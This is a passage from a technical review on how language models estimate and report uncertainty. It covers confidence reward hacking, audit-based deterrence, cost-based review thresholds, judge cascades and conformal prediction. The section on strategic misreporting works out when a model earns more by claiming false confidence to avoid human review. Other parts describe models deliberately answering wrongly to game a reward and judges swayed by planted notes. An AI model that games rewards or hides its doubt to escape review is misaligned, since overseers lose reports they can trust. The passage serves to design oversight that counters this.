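Doubling the Brier weight violates the second condition. At zero confidence, a right answer then earns 1 − 2 = −1 and a wrong one earns 0. With a weight of 1, both earn 0. Checking confidence near zero is enough because the first condition ensures that the reward for a right answer minus the reward for a wrong one never decreases as confidence rises.

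With a logarithmic reward, deliberate errors can be profitable at any weight, because ln *c* has no lower limit as *c* approaches zero. A small enough weight limits this to extremely low confidence. At a weight of about 0.19, deliberate errors are profitable only on questions the model has less than about a 1.3% chance of getting right, and Tan and colleagues saw no hacking at that setting. Keeping the stated confidence between 1/203 and 202/203 would remove the remaining incentive.

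The theory also connects these rewards to the exam with penalties. A model's confidence determines what it should do at every possible threshold: answer if the confidence is above the threshold and decline otherwise. The reward in RLCR equals the average exam score over all thresholds, with each threshold *t* weighted by 2(1 − *t*). Other weights give other safe rewards, some of which penalize overconfidence more heavily. In one of these, a right answer scores *c* and a wrong one scores *c* + ln(1 − *c*), so a wrong answer at a confidence of 0.9 scores −1.40, compared with −0.81 in RLCR.

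That could suit a review scheme in which missing an error is much worse than doing an unnecessary review. But a reward that is safe from hacking may still train a model poorly. On easy DeepMath questions, the model's accuracy was 33% when trained with this reward and 53% when trained with correctness alone. The training algorithm can also undermine a sound reward, as GRPO's division by the standard deviation did in the gene experiments described earlier. Tan and colleagues left that division out.

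### Fixing the answer before training its confidence

Confidence reward hacking is possible only if the confidence reward can influence the answer. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (Jenane, Walha and colleagues, 2026) removes that influence by generating all the answers first. During training, the model receives a question and its finished answer, reasons about how likely the answer is to be wrong, and states an uncertainty between 0 and 1. The reward depends only on that number. The training updates only a LoRA adapter, which the developer switches on only after the model has answered, so the training doesn't change the answers.

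Jenane and colleagues compared two rewards in this arrangement. One was the Brier score, which is safe to use alone here because the model can't change its answer. The other compared the stated uncertainty with a target based on how much several sampled answers differed in meaning. To obtain the target, they converted this spread into a probability of error using labelled examples. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on factual questions and also tested it on school mathematics:

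| Training | Factual questions: ECE | Factual questions: AUROC | School mathematics: ECE | School mathematics: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, with reasoning about uncertainty | 34.2% | 0.66 | 22.3% | 0.62 |
| Brier score | 15.7% | 0.83 | 33.3% | 0.67 |
| Spread of sampled answers | 7.2% | 0.82 | 3.2% | 0.67 |

The target based on spread gave much better calibration, especially on the unfamiliar subject, while discrimination was about the same. But like semantic entropy, it can't detect a mistake that every sampled answer contains, so it rewards the model for being confident in that mistake. The Brier score would penalize that confidence because it uses the actual result. A developer mainly worried about confident errors might prefer the Brier score and correct the model's calibration afterwards.

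A separate confidence adapter also needs retraining on new answers whenever the model is trained further, because the adapter describes the answers of one version of the model. DCPO avoids this by training answers and confidence together.

### Strategic misreporting

A model might also form a reasonable estimate of its chance of being right but report a different one because of what the report will trigger. For example, it might claim 95% confidence to avoid review. This differs from inflation, in which training raises confidence regardless of what that confidence triggers, and from confidence reward hacking, in which the model states its confidence accurately but deliberately gives a wrong answer.

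To misreport its uncertainty, a model would need at least three things: a better estimate than the one it reports, information about how the oversight scheme uses the report, and a tendency to favour one outcome over another. Training could create that tendency unintentionally. If a developer scores an agent on how many tasks it completes without help, every review lowers the score, and the agent can avoid reviews by stating high confidence.

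A small example shows the incentive. An accepted answer earns the model 1, and an answer sent for review earns 0.8. If an audit of accepted answers finds an error, the model gets −3 instead of 1. The answer has a 60% chance of being right, and the developer audits a random share *a* of accepted answers. Claiming high confidence then earns, on average,

1 − *a* × 0.4 × 4 = 1 − 1.6*a*.

This is less than 0.8 only if *a* is above 12.5%. With fewer audits than that, the model earns more by hiding its doubt. The same calculation for other audit rates gives the confidence below which asking for review pays more:

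| Share of accepted answers audited | Asking for review pays more when the chance of being right is below |
|---|---|
| 5% | Never |
| 12.5% | 60% |
| 25% | 80% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 100% | 95% |

At an audit rate of 5%, even an answer that is certain to be wrong earns at least as much when the model reports confidence as when it reports uncertainty. These figures also assume that audits find every error. If they find only half, the developer has to double the audit rate to get the same effect.

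Raising the reward for sending an answer to review is often easier than auditing more. If that reward were 0.95 instead of 0.8 in the original example, an audit rate just above 3.1% would be enough to deter the model from hiding its doubts. But if the reward were the full 1, any chance of an audit would give the model reason to send every answer it doubted even slightly to a reviewer. The reward therefore has to be high enough to discourage hiding doubts, but not so high that it floods reviewers.

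Audits change this incentive only for errors the model has some reason to suspect. A model that is wrong but honestly estimates a 99% chance of being right would claim high confidence under any of these audit rates. Audits can still find such errors, but the penalty doesn't make the model report them.

Strategic misreporting probably doesn't explain much of the overconfidence in current models. Many models are overconfident even in simple tests where nothing depends on the number they give, and ordinary training accounts for this without any strategy. A model may also have no better estimate to hide. In many applications, it has no information about how much uncertainty triggers a review, and its training never linked reviews to reward. But agents increasingly work in settings where instructions, logs or past feedback reveal how the oversight works, so a developer can't assume the threshold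 will stay unknown.

In experiments with stated scoring rules, Kalai and colleagues found that models decline to answer more often when the penalty for errors is higher. Some models can therefore adjust how they express uncertainty when the stakes change, which misreporting would require. But those models were following a stated rule, and an honest model should also decline more often under a higher penalty, so the result isn't evidence of misreporting. The hacking experiments show that training can shape answers and confidence to fit a reward, but they don't test whether a model hides its actual estimates.

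A direct test would give a model the same questions under different descriptions of what low confidence leads to. The model would be told in one condition that reporting low confidence sends the answer for review and lowers its score, and in the other that it has no effect. If stated confidence were higher in the first condition but accuracy were the same, the described consequences would be influencing the report. A probe trained on the model's activations could help show whether its internal signs of doubt had also changed. If they hadn't, misreporting would be a more likely explanation than a real change in confidence. The probe would need to be validated under both descriptions, because changing the prompt can also change the activations.

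### Safeguards

The most reliable protection is to keep the signal that controls review out of the reward, including indirectly. A bonus for finishing without help indirectly rewards confidence, as does choosing between training checkpoints by their average confidence. A developer can score every training answer on its correctness, whether or not it went to review, and reserve at least one signal that no stage of training uses.

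Where labels are scarce, an external check is a better substitute for them than the model's confidence. He and colleagues point to tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding it, for example by running a program against tests or verifying a formal proof. The result doesn't change when the model becomes more confident. A developer who uses a confidence reward anyway should keep the run short and test accuracy often on a labelled set. In the run by Lu and colleagues, accuracy fell from 73% to zero in 50 steps, so a test every 100 steps could have missed the peak.

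To train the confidence number itself, a developer can either use a reward that passes the test above or train confidence separately on fixed answers. In either case, the developer should track accuracy on hard questions and the share of answers with confidence near zero. Confidence reward hacking would make that accuracy fall and that share rise.

Finally, the developer can compare signals that depend on different information. If stated confidence rises during training but agreement among sampled answers does not, the model may have learned only to state higher confidence. Comparing signals offers little protection if they come from the same information. In the run that ended at zero accuracy, self-certainty rose and entropy fell, which both indicated growing confidence, but both were computed from the same next-token probabilities. Agreement can also mislead, because training on majority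 votes can lead a model to give the same answer every time. Outputs on which the signals disagree are good candidates for review. When all the signals improve together, the developer needs labelled answers to tell whether accuracy has improved too.

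## Deciding which outputs get reviewed

A developer who has a tested uncertainty signal and keeps it out of the training reward still has to choose a review threshold, the confidence below which an output goes to a person or a stronger model. If the developer can buy as much review as the threshold requires, costs determine where to set it. If review capacity is fixed, the developer has to choose among outputs, so their ranking matters more.

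### A threshold from costs

Suppose a review costs *r*, an accepted error costs *L*, and the model's calibrated confidence in an output is *c*. Accepting the output without review loses (1 − *c*) × *L* on average, so review is worth its cost when

(1 − *c*) × *L* > *r*,

which puts the threshold at 1 − *r*/*L*. With a $2 review and a $40 error, the threshold is 1 − 2/40 = 0.95, the same as in the earlier example with a $1 review and a $20 error. The idea is much older than language models: Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, cite work by Chow from 1970 and Elkan from 2001 for thresholds that follow from costs.

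The formula assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only a share *d*, the threshold becomes 1 − *r*/(*d* × *L*). If they catch 70% of errors, for example, it falls to 1 − 2/28, or about 0.93. Less reliable reviewers should see fewer outputs because each review is less likely to catch an error.

Reviewers can also turn right answers into wrong ones. If they do this to a share *f* of the right answers they see, and each such mistake also costs *L*, then

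threshold = 1 − (*r*/*L* + *f*) / (*d* + *f*).

With *f* at 2%, the threshold drops again, to about 0.90.

One confidence threshold rarely suits every output. If an error costs $5, a $2 review is worthwhile only when confidence is below 0.60, but if an error costs $400, the same review is worthwhile whenever confidence is below 0.995. In *RADE*, a framework for comparing whole deployments, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) describe an assistant that in one morning rewrites a meeting note, looks up a supplier's return policy and considers an action on a customer's account. They argue that such a system should route requests by how serious a failure would be as well as how likely it is.

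Some harms, such as a severe clinical error or the disclosure of sensitive personal data, can't be given a defensible numerical weight. Abbas and colleagues leave these harms out of the weighted calculation and set a maximum probability for each. Such limits are hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 accepted outputs contains a severe error, a developer would need about 30,000 labelled outputs with no severe errors among them. Reviewing every output that could cause such a harm, or preventing the model from taking the action, is often more practical. For example, an assistant might draft the explanation of a refund but need a separate check before issuing the refund.

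### When review capacity is fixed

A team that can review only 100 outputs a day should rank them from highest to lowest expected loss, (1 − *c*) × *L*, where *c* is the model's confidence that the output is correct and *L* is the cost of an error. An output with a 10% chance of a $400 error then comes before one with a 60% chance of a $5 error. If all errors cost the same, the team reviews the least confident outputs first.

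Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, give a formula for the result when reviewers are always right:

combined accuracy = model accuracy + share reviewed × review efficiency,

where review efficiency is the share of reviewed outputs that were wrong. The model in the report's first example is right on 70% of 1,000 answers, and staff can check 10% of them. Random checks have an efficiency of 30% and raise accuracy to 73%. A signal that fills the queue with 60 wrong answers and 40 right ones raises it to 76%, and a perfect signal to 80%.

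The last output reviewed each day shows whether the team is the right size. If the hundredth and last output has 0.90 confidence and an error in it would cost $40, reviewing it saves $4 on average and costs $2, so another reviewer would save more than they cost. If that output has 0.98 confidence, the review saves only $0.80 on average, which is less than it costs.

Kivlichan and colleagues also compared sending reviewers the online comments with the highest toxicity scores with sending them those scored closest to 50%, where the classifier was least certain. They trained classifiers on Wikipedia discussions and tested them on comments from news sites, which covered different topics and were less often toxic. Choosing comments by uncertainty consistently made the classifier and reviewers perform better together. A comment with a toxicity score of 99% is probably toxic, so checking it seldom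 changes the decision. A classifier's Brier score was a poor predictor of how well it performed with reviewers, as one would expect when the review queue depends only on how comments are ranked.

### Training a second model to predict errors

Several weak signals can make a stronger one. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a second model to predict when a language model's content-moderation decisions were right. The language model answers with one digit, which means yes, no, not enough evidence, or not covered by the policy. The second model is a ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights. Its inputs are:

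- measures computed from the token probabilities, such as entropy and the gap between the two most probable tokens
- the language model's stated confidence
- whether the language model gave one of the two inconclusive answers.

The inconclusive answers also help in deciding who should act. A senior reviewer should handle cases where evidence is missing, and whoever writes the policy should handle gaps in it.

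The tests used 1,680 English texts and 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. For GPT-4o mini, the method raised AUROC from 0.84 with the best single signal to 0.93 on the texts, and from 0.84 to 0.89 on the videos. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, it lowered AUROC on the videos from 0.75 to 0.68.

Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of a missed error, which they estimated from the customers a platform would lose. On the texts, they report a total cost for GPT-4o mini of $38 with the second model, $132 with the best single signal and $127 with no review. But $38 is too low to cover the reviews. If 150 missed errors cost $127, each costs about $0.85 and each review about $0.54, so the 148 reviews alone would cost $80. The total is too low because the cost formula credits each caught error twice, first by leaving out its cost and then by subtracting it.

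The reported F1 scores make it possible to work out how many errors each rule caught and to recalculate the costs. The table sets the cost of a missed error at $1 and a review at $0.64:

| Rule | Outputs reviewed | Errors caught, of 150 | Cost of reviews | Cost of missed errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | $0 | $150 | $150 |
| Gap between the top two tokens | 331 | 117 | $212 | $33 | $245 |
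| Second model | 148 | 105 | $95 | $45 | $140 |

At these prices, the second model still saves money, but 7% instead of 70%. Review saves money only if more than 64% of the reviewed outputs are wrong. Of the outputs the second model sent for review, 71% were wrong, compared with 35% for the single signal. By the same calculation, the second model saved money for only two of the seven language models tested on texts and for none of the nine tested on videos.

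Different costs could reverse the ranking. With a $2 review and a $40 error, the counts in the table would give totals of $6,000 without review, $1,982 with the single signal and $2,096 with the second model. Bachar and colleagues tuned the second model's threshold for expensive reviews, so the model would need a new threshold at these prices. A new threshold might also be better at the original prices, because they chose theirs by minimizing the formula that counts each caught error twice. For a calibrated score, minimizing that formula gives a threshold of 1 − 0.64/2 = 0.68, while the cost rule gives 1 − 0.64 = 0.36.

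*Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate model that needs only the question and the answer, so it works with services that hide token probabilities. The model, an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model, was fine-tuned on labelled answers from seven models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, across 20 benchmarks. On new questions, its AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.61 for the answering models' stated confidence.

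Pinocchio does more than recognize hard questions. On 397 questions that some of the seven models got right and others got wrong, it tended to score the right answers higher. But its input could name the benchmark and the answering model, and without this information its AUROC was lower, at 0.81. A company's own questions don't come from a named benchmark, so 0.81 is probably closer to what it should expect.

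The ranking transferred to new models better than the calibration did. Average AUROC was 0.81 across thirteen models absent from the training data, but on four of them ECE was between 0.21 and 0.30, far too high for a cost-based threshold. Recalibrating on 100 labelled answers from each model reduced it to between 0.05 and 0.06. A team with a fixed review capacity could use such a predictor immediately, but one with a cost-based threshold would have to label some answers first.

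### Passing unsure cases to a stronger judge

The reviewer can also be another model. In a cascade, a cheap model judges every item and passes the ones it is unsure about to a more expensive model, as the reward-model router described earlier did during training. Li and colleagues tested this with JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. JEV costs about $0.04 per 1,000 judgments, compared with $12 for GPT-6. It chooses between two answers to a prompt, and the system accepts the choice if JEV's probability for it, averaged over both orders of showing the answers, reaches the threshold.

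| Test set | Pairs | JEV alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Sent to GPT-6 | Cost relative to GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 1,340 | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench | 270 | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| PPE | 400 | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 68% | 69% |
| JudgeBench, answers from another model | 170 | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 89% | 91% |

The first two rows use a threshold of 0.9, which Li and colleagues fixed before the test. The last two come from a live trial on new material, with thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99. The cascade roughly matched GPT-6 everywhere, but it saved much less where JEV was weak. JEV did well when the verdict was evident from the text and badly when it had to work out a result, as in mathematics, code and logic puzzles.

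For the live trial, Li and colleagues chose each threshold from 100 labelled pairs. They allowed the cascade to be at most two percentage points less accurate than GPT-6 and took the cheapest threshold that met the limit. The obvious way to apply the limit is to the measured difference in accuracy. In simulations, though, this broke the limit on new data 40% to 50% of the time, because the rule uses up the whole allowance and leaves no room for chance. A safer version applies the limit to a pessimistic estimate:

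average difference − 1.645 × standard deviation / √*n* ≥ −0.02,

where each of the *n* items counts as −1 if only GPT-6 was right, +1 if only the cascade was right and 0 otherwise. On PPE, a threshold of 0.9 lost exactly two points, which the simple version would accept. The pessimistic estimate was a loss of 4.3 points, so the rule chose 0.95 instead. With about 100 labels, the safer version broke the limit in about 5% of simulations, and in fewer than 1% when each benchmark had its own threshold.

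Either version can fail when its labels come from the wrong mix of tasks. When GPT-5.6 was the stronger judge, Li and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.7 using 64 pairs from RewardBench and only 32 from JudgeBench. On new JudgeBench pairs, the cascade was 4.8 points less accurate than GPT-5.6 alone.

The choice of first judge matters too. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) compared 14 cheap judges, whose accuracy on JudgeBench ranged from 67% to 85%. A cascade with a good cheap judge in front of Claude Opus 5.5 matched Opus's 91.7% on LLMBar, a test of instruction following, while sending Opus only 17% of the pairs. On JudgeBench, cascades that sent Opus 41% and 60% of the pairs reached 91.5% and 92.3%, compared with 94.4% for Opus alone. Adding a note addressed to the judge to the worse answer reversed between 0% and 49% of the verdicts that had been correct, depending on the judge.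 A judge that will read text from users should be tested for this kind of manipulation before it decides what to escalate.

If many outputs answer the same prompt, it may be better to have the expensive model write a reference answer than to escalate outputs to it. Subramanian had GPT-5.6 write one reference for each prompt. With these references, 11 of the 14 cheap judges scored between 90% and 93% on JudgeBench without any escalation.

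### Errors that both judges make

Escalation repairs an error only if the second judge gets the item right. On the full set of 350 JudgeBench pairs, JEV made 75 errors, and GPT-6 made the same mistake on 15 of them. GPT-6 also got 9 pairs wrong that JEV got right:

| | GPT-6 right | GPT-6 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| JEV right | 266 | 9 |
| JEV wrong | 60 | 15 |

Even a rule that always picked the right judge would leave those 15 errors, for an accuracy of 95.7%.

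These counts give the *d* and *f* in the threshold formula. GPT-6 corrects 60 of 75 errors, so *d* is 0.80, and it changes 9 of 275 right verdicts to wrong ones, so *f* is 0.033. If these rates were the same at every confidence level, the threshold would be 0.96 even with GPT-6 free to use, because above that confidence escalation would introduce more errors than it corrected. A cascade can avoid those added errors by not escalating such verdicts, which is how it can beat the stronger judge, as it did on RewardBench.

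Shared errors are a bigger problem when the first judge is confident in its wrong ratings. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had models rate texts such as essays and chatbot replies against written criteria. They took JEV's 12 most confident errors on each of seven benchmarks and checked how three language models had rated the same items. The language models gave the same wrong rating as JEV in 242 of 252 cases (96%), compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. For a second cheap judge, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 87% and 48%.

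Not all of these were clear mistakes. On the benchmarks with several human raters, 62 of JEV's 72 most confident errors were on items the raters disagreed about. Still, the pattern limits what a cascade can gain. Even with thresholds chosen on the test data, no cascade that began with JEV and used one of these language models as its second judge beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points. But most cascades could match the best language model for less than half its cost. A cascade of similar models is therefore likely to save money without improving accuracy much. Better accuracy requires a second check with different information, such as running the code or having an expert consult the source.

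### A large trial of score-based human review

The best evidence that a model's score can safely set the amount of human review comes from breast screening. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. A Swedish trial (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*) randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard or to a system in which an AI model scored each examination from 1 to 10 and the score determined the number of readings. According to Springer Medicine, examinations scored 1 to 9 got one reading and those scored 10 got two.

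| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The groups were almost the same size. The higher share of cancers found at screening was statistically significant (*p* = 0.031). Cancers diagnosed between screenings, the trial's main outcome, were 12% less common per woman with AI, but the 95% interval ran from 35% less common to 18% more common. The trial therefore showed that the AI-supported system was not meaningfully worse on this outcome, but not that it was better. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% in an interim analysis, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

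The score estimated the risk of cancer, not the model's uncertainty. An examination that the model rated as almost certain to show cancer would get a high score and a second reading, but an uncertainty rule could leave it out because it would select the doubtful examinations. The trial didn't test an uncertainty rule, though in practice the two rules might choose similar examinations. Fewer than 1 woman in 100 in the trial had cancer, so a calibrated model would put nearly every examination below a 50% chance of cancer, where a higher risk also means more uncertainty.

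The AI model also marked suspicious areas on the images, so the trial can't separate the effect of the marks from the effect of changing the number of readings. The trial took place in one country with one AI system, one type of mammography device and fairly experienced radiologists. Every examination still got at least one human reading, so the result is weak support for accepting confident outputs with no human check.

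Updating a model can also change who gets a second reading. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a mammography model on the same kind of 10-point scale. The newer version scored 93.5% of the cancers found at screening as 10, up from 87.1% with the older version. Both versions scored about 45% of the cancers diagnosed between screenings as 10, so more than half of those cancers would have fallen below the cut-off for a second reading.

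### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Suppose a model assigns probabilities to four options and the developer wants sets that include the right option at least 90% of the time. The developer takes 99 questions with known answers and records, for each, 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option. In general, the cut-off is the *k*-th smallest of these *n* scores, where

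*k* = (*n* + 1) × 0.9, rounded up.

Here *k* is 90. If the ninetieth smallest score is 0.8, every later set includes all options with a probability of at least 0.2.

If the model assigns the four options probabilities of 75%, 15%, 6% and 4%, the set has one member and the system can go ahead. If it assigns them 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, the set has two members and a person should choose between them. Ren, Dixit and colleagues used this approach in *Robots That Ask for Help* (2023), in which a language model proposed a robot's next actions. If a robot has to fetch a bowl from a table with two bowls, its set might include both, and the robot would then ask which one the person wants.

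The 90% guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are uncalibrated, but it requires new questions to come from the same source as the 99 used for calibration, and it can fail after fine-tuning or a change in what users ask. The 90% is also an average over all questions, so the rate can be much lower for one subject than for another.

A more important limit for a review scheme is that the guarantee applies to all sets together and may not hold for one-member sets alone. Suppose 1,000 questions produce 1,000 sets, of which 500 have one member and 100 lack the right answer. The guarantee holds, but if all 100 misses are among the one-member sets, only 80% of the answers that skip review are right. This matters less for the robot, because its overall success rate counts the cases in which a person helps. A developer who needs to limit errors among accepted outputs should bound that error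 rate directly. *Trust or Escalate*, a 2025 method that Rao and Callison-Burch cite, takes a similar approach, using labelled examples to set a threshold that guarantees a level of agreement with people.

A conformal guarantee doesn't improve the uncertainty signal it relies on. Hayes and colleagues tested a conformal method and several measures of agreement on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to hard questions, and all of them ranked right and wrong answers little better than chance. A method with a weak signal can still meet a 90% target, but it produces large sets of possible answers and sends most questions to a person.

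### Naming the accuracy target in the prompt

A developer could state the required accuracy in the prompt and train the model to decline questions accordingly, rather than apply a threshold outside the model. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the exam scoring described earlier. Declining scores 0 and a wrong answer loses *p*/(1 − *p*) points, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds the target *p*.

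An earlier attempt to train one model on many targets had failed, with the model declining about equally often whatever target the prompt gave. He and colleagues trace the failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which hides how large the reward differences are, as it did in the gene experiments. In a group of four wrong answers and four refusals, each refusal earns 0, while each wrong answer earns −1 with a target of 0.5 and −9 with a target of 0.9. After the division, each wrong answer has an advantage of −1 and each refusal +1 with either target. Without the division, the advantages are ±0.5 for the lower target and ±4.5 for the higher one.

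Without the division, however, questions with high targets can dominate training. He and colleagues therefore multiply all the rewards for a target by (1 − *p*)^*b* and raise *b* from 0 to 1 during training. This doesn't change when answering is the better choice, because every reward for a given target is multiplied by the same positive number.

They trained Qwen3-4B-Base this way and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions the model declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, on average nine points short of the highest target. If the averages are treated as one pool of questions, wrong answers fell from about 26% of all questions to 10%, but right answers also fell, from about 55% to 41%, because the model declined more often.

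The method could suit a product whose users need different levels of caution and can accept approximate ones. A developer who has to meet a particular error rate should still measure accuracy at each setting.

### Agents that stop to ask

An agent working through a long task has to decide when to interrupt a person. The cost rule still applies, but a per-step threshold can be misleading. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps, each with an independent 98% chance of being right. Every step passes a threshold of 0.95, but the chance that all 20 are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. If a failed task costs $40, the expected loss is about $13. Asking a person about every step at $2 each would cost $40, so a single check of the finished work is better as long as it costs less than $13 and catches most failures.

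A check at the end comes too late for steps the agent can't undo, such as sending a payment or deleting a file. Abbas and colleagues recommend verifying actions like these before the agent takes them. The start of a task is also a good time for the agent to ask the user questions, because a misread instruction can waste every later step. The user can supply information the agent lacks, whereas a reviewer who sees only the finished work may not know what the user meant.

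These rules need a confidence estimate for each step, and good results on finished outputs may not carry over to individual steps. Li and colleagues, for example, did not test whether JEV's confidence works inside an agent, where one error can affect everything that follows. The agent also needs a reason to ask for help, and as the audit example in the previous section showed, an agent that loses reward for every request has an incentive to hide its doubts.

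### What a queue of hard cases does to reviewers

A good signal sends reviewers harder cases and a higher share of wrong answers. In the opening example, 30% of all answers are wrong, but a good signal might raise that to 60% in the review queue. Reviewers who come to expect errors may start to overturn right answers. Reviewers who see the model's suggestion and can't settle a case may accept it. Hard cases probably also take longer to review. If the average review costs $4 instead of $2, the confidence threshold for reviewing a possible $40 error falls from 0.95 to 0.90.

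The values of *r*, *d* and *f* should therefore come from the actual queue, not from a trial on ordinary outputs. A developer can add outputs with known answers to the queue and record how long each review takes, how many errors reviewers catch and how many right answers they change. To test whether the queue itself affects reviewers' judgment, the developer can give some of the same outputs to other reviewers in a set with the ordinary mix of outputs. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) describes a test in radiology that could serve as a model. Radiologists read a set of screening mammograms in which half of the women had cancer, and the images had already been assessed in ordinary screening.

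Mixing in ordinary outputs also gives reviewers some easier work, but it takes up capacity. If 10 of 100 daily reviews go to known answers, the team has to skip the 10 lowest-ranked real cases. When the queue is well ordered, those cases have the lowest expected loss, so the team can easily estimate the expected loss from skipping them using the model's confidence in them.

With a fixed confidence threshold, the number of outputs that fall below it changes from day to day and may sometimes exceed what reviewers can handle. A sudden rise may mean that users have begun asking unfamiliar questions, so accepting the excess outputs without review would in effect lower the threshold just when the model is least reliable. Holding those outputs until a reviewer is free is safer if users can wait. Otherwise, the system can decline to answer.

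## Finding confident errors with audits and red-teaming

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, sends the 2,000 it is least confident in to reviewers and accepts the other 8,000. If 30% of the reviewed outputs are wrong, the reviewers see 600 errors. If only 2% of the accepted outputs are wrong, another 160 errors, or 21% of the total, reach users even if the reviewers catch every error they see.

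A higher threshold would catch some of them, but each catch would take more reviews. Suppose the error rate is 4% in the next 2,000 outputs by confidence and 2% in the 2,000 after that:

| Outputs reviewed | Errors in the latest 2,000 | Reviews per error caught | Errors that still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 600 | 3.3 | 160 |
| 4,000 | 80 | 25 | 80 |
| 6,000 | 40 | 50 | 40 |

If a review costs $2 and an error costs $40, review is worth the money only where more than 5% of outputs are wrong, so under the cost rule from the previous section the developer would stop after the first 2,000. That may be the right decision, but the developer still doesn't know what the 160 errors are. They may be scattered across every subject, or 50 of them may be the same mistake about one drug. The model was highly confident in all of them, so the developer needs information beyond the confidence score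 to find out.

### Where confident errors come from

A model that learned a false belief in training will tend to repeat it however often someone asks. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted wrong answers that kept the same meaning across a model's main answer and 15 further samples. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. On science questions, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as model size increased, but repeated errors stayed level or became slightly more common, so they made up a growing share of the mistakes. Tan and colleagues did not establish why models repeat errors, but they suggest misconceptions in the training data as one possible cause.

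Unfamiliar inputs are another source of confident errors, and people are poor at guessing which inputs will be unfamiliar to a model. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used more than 3,000 demonstrations to train a robot arm to grasp objects. The arm succeeded about 65% of the time in ordinary conditions. Changing the height of the table by a few centimetres cut this to about 10%, while a person standing close to the table made almost no difference. Language models have the same problem. For example, the models that Lin and colleagues fine-tuned on elementary science were badly overconfident about law and engineering.

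### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

Some confident errors are harder to explain, because the model answers the same question correctly when the prompt is worded differently. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such errors in Mistral, Llama and Gemma models, using two sets of general-knowledge questions. To count, an error had to pass three tests:

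1. The model had shown that it knew the answer. It answered the plain question six times, once by always taking the most probable token and five times by random sampling, and all six answers matched the correct one.
2. The model then gave a wrong answer when the question came in a different setting, such as a child asking for help with a school project.
3. The model's certainty in the wrong answer was above a threshold.

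Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that minimized the combined number of certain errors and uncertain right answers, using equal numbers of right and wrong answers. With the natural mix, in which right answers are far more common, the threshold would have been lower and more errors would have counted as certain. Even with the stricter threshold, 10% to 40% of the errors counted as certain.

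The child's request and the dialogue with deliberate spelling mistakes might have invited wrong answers. A follow-up paper, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), used 56 everyday prompts that human raters judged neutral. High-certainty errors still made up 9% to 43% of the errors on known questions. Some errors appeared even when the prompt asked for accuracy. For example, Llama-3.1-8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal when asked plainly, but named the Arctic fox when the prompt also told it to be truthful.

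The follow-up also checked whether six right answers indicate knowledge. The researchers took the average difference in activations between right and wrong answers and added it to the model's activations while it answered. This can bring out knowledge the model already has, but it can't supply a missing fact. It corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known trivia questions, compared with 5% to 7% on questions the model had failed all six times. The gap supports using six right answers as a sign of knowledge, although most errors in both groups remained.

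The range of 9% to 43% is a share of the errors on known questions, not of all answers. With everyday prompts, Mistral-7B got about 4.9% of known trivia questions wrong, and about 18% of those errors were high-certainty by token probability, so roughly 0.9% of its answers to questions it knew were high-certainty errors. On the harder set, Natural Questions, the same calculation gives about 3.6%. Rates this low can still matter after a threshold has removed most other errors, as with the 2% in the opening example.

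Neither larger size nor instruction tuning reliably reduced confident errors. Gemma-2-27B was about as certain of its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version, and sometimes slightly more so. The most confident 20% or so of errors had a probability of at least 0.5 in the base Mistral model and at least 0.9 in the instruction-tuned version. With a certainty threshold fitted separately to each model, the results were mixed. On Natural Questions, the share of Mistral's errors that counted as certain after instruction tuning fell from 40% to 29% by token probability but rose from 20% to 31% by semantic entropy. These models are small by current standards, so the rates may differ in newer systems.

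Rewording the question could expose some of these errors. *HACK* compared the high-certainty errors that the same model made on Natural Questions under different kinds of everyday prompts. The errors overlapped far more than chance would predict, so they were not just noise. But assuming the sets were about the same size, only 23% to 58% of the errors under one kind of prompt reappeared as high-certainty errors under another. Sampling the same prompt again would miss many errors that a different wording would reveal.

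### Signals that catch some confident errors

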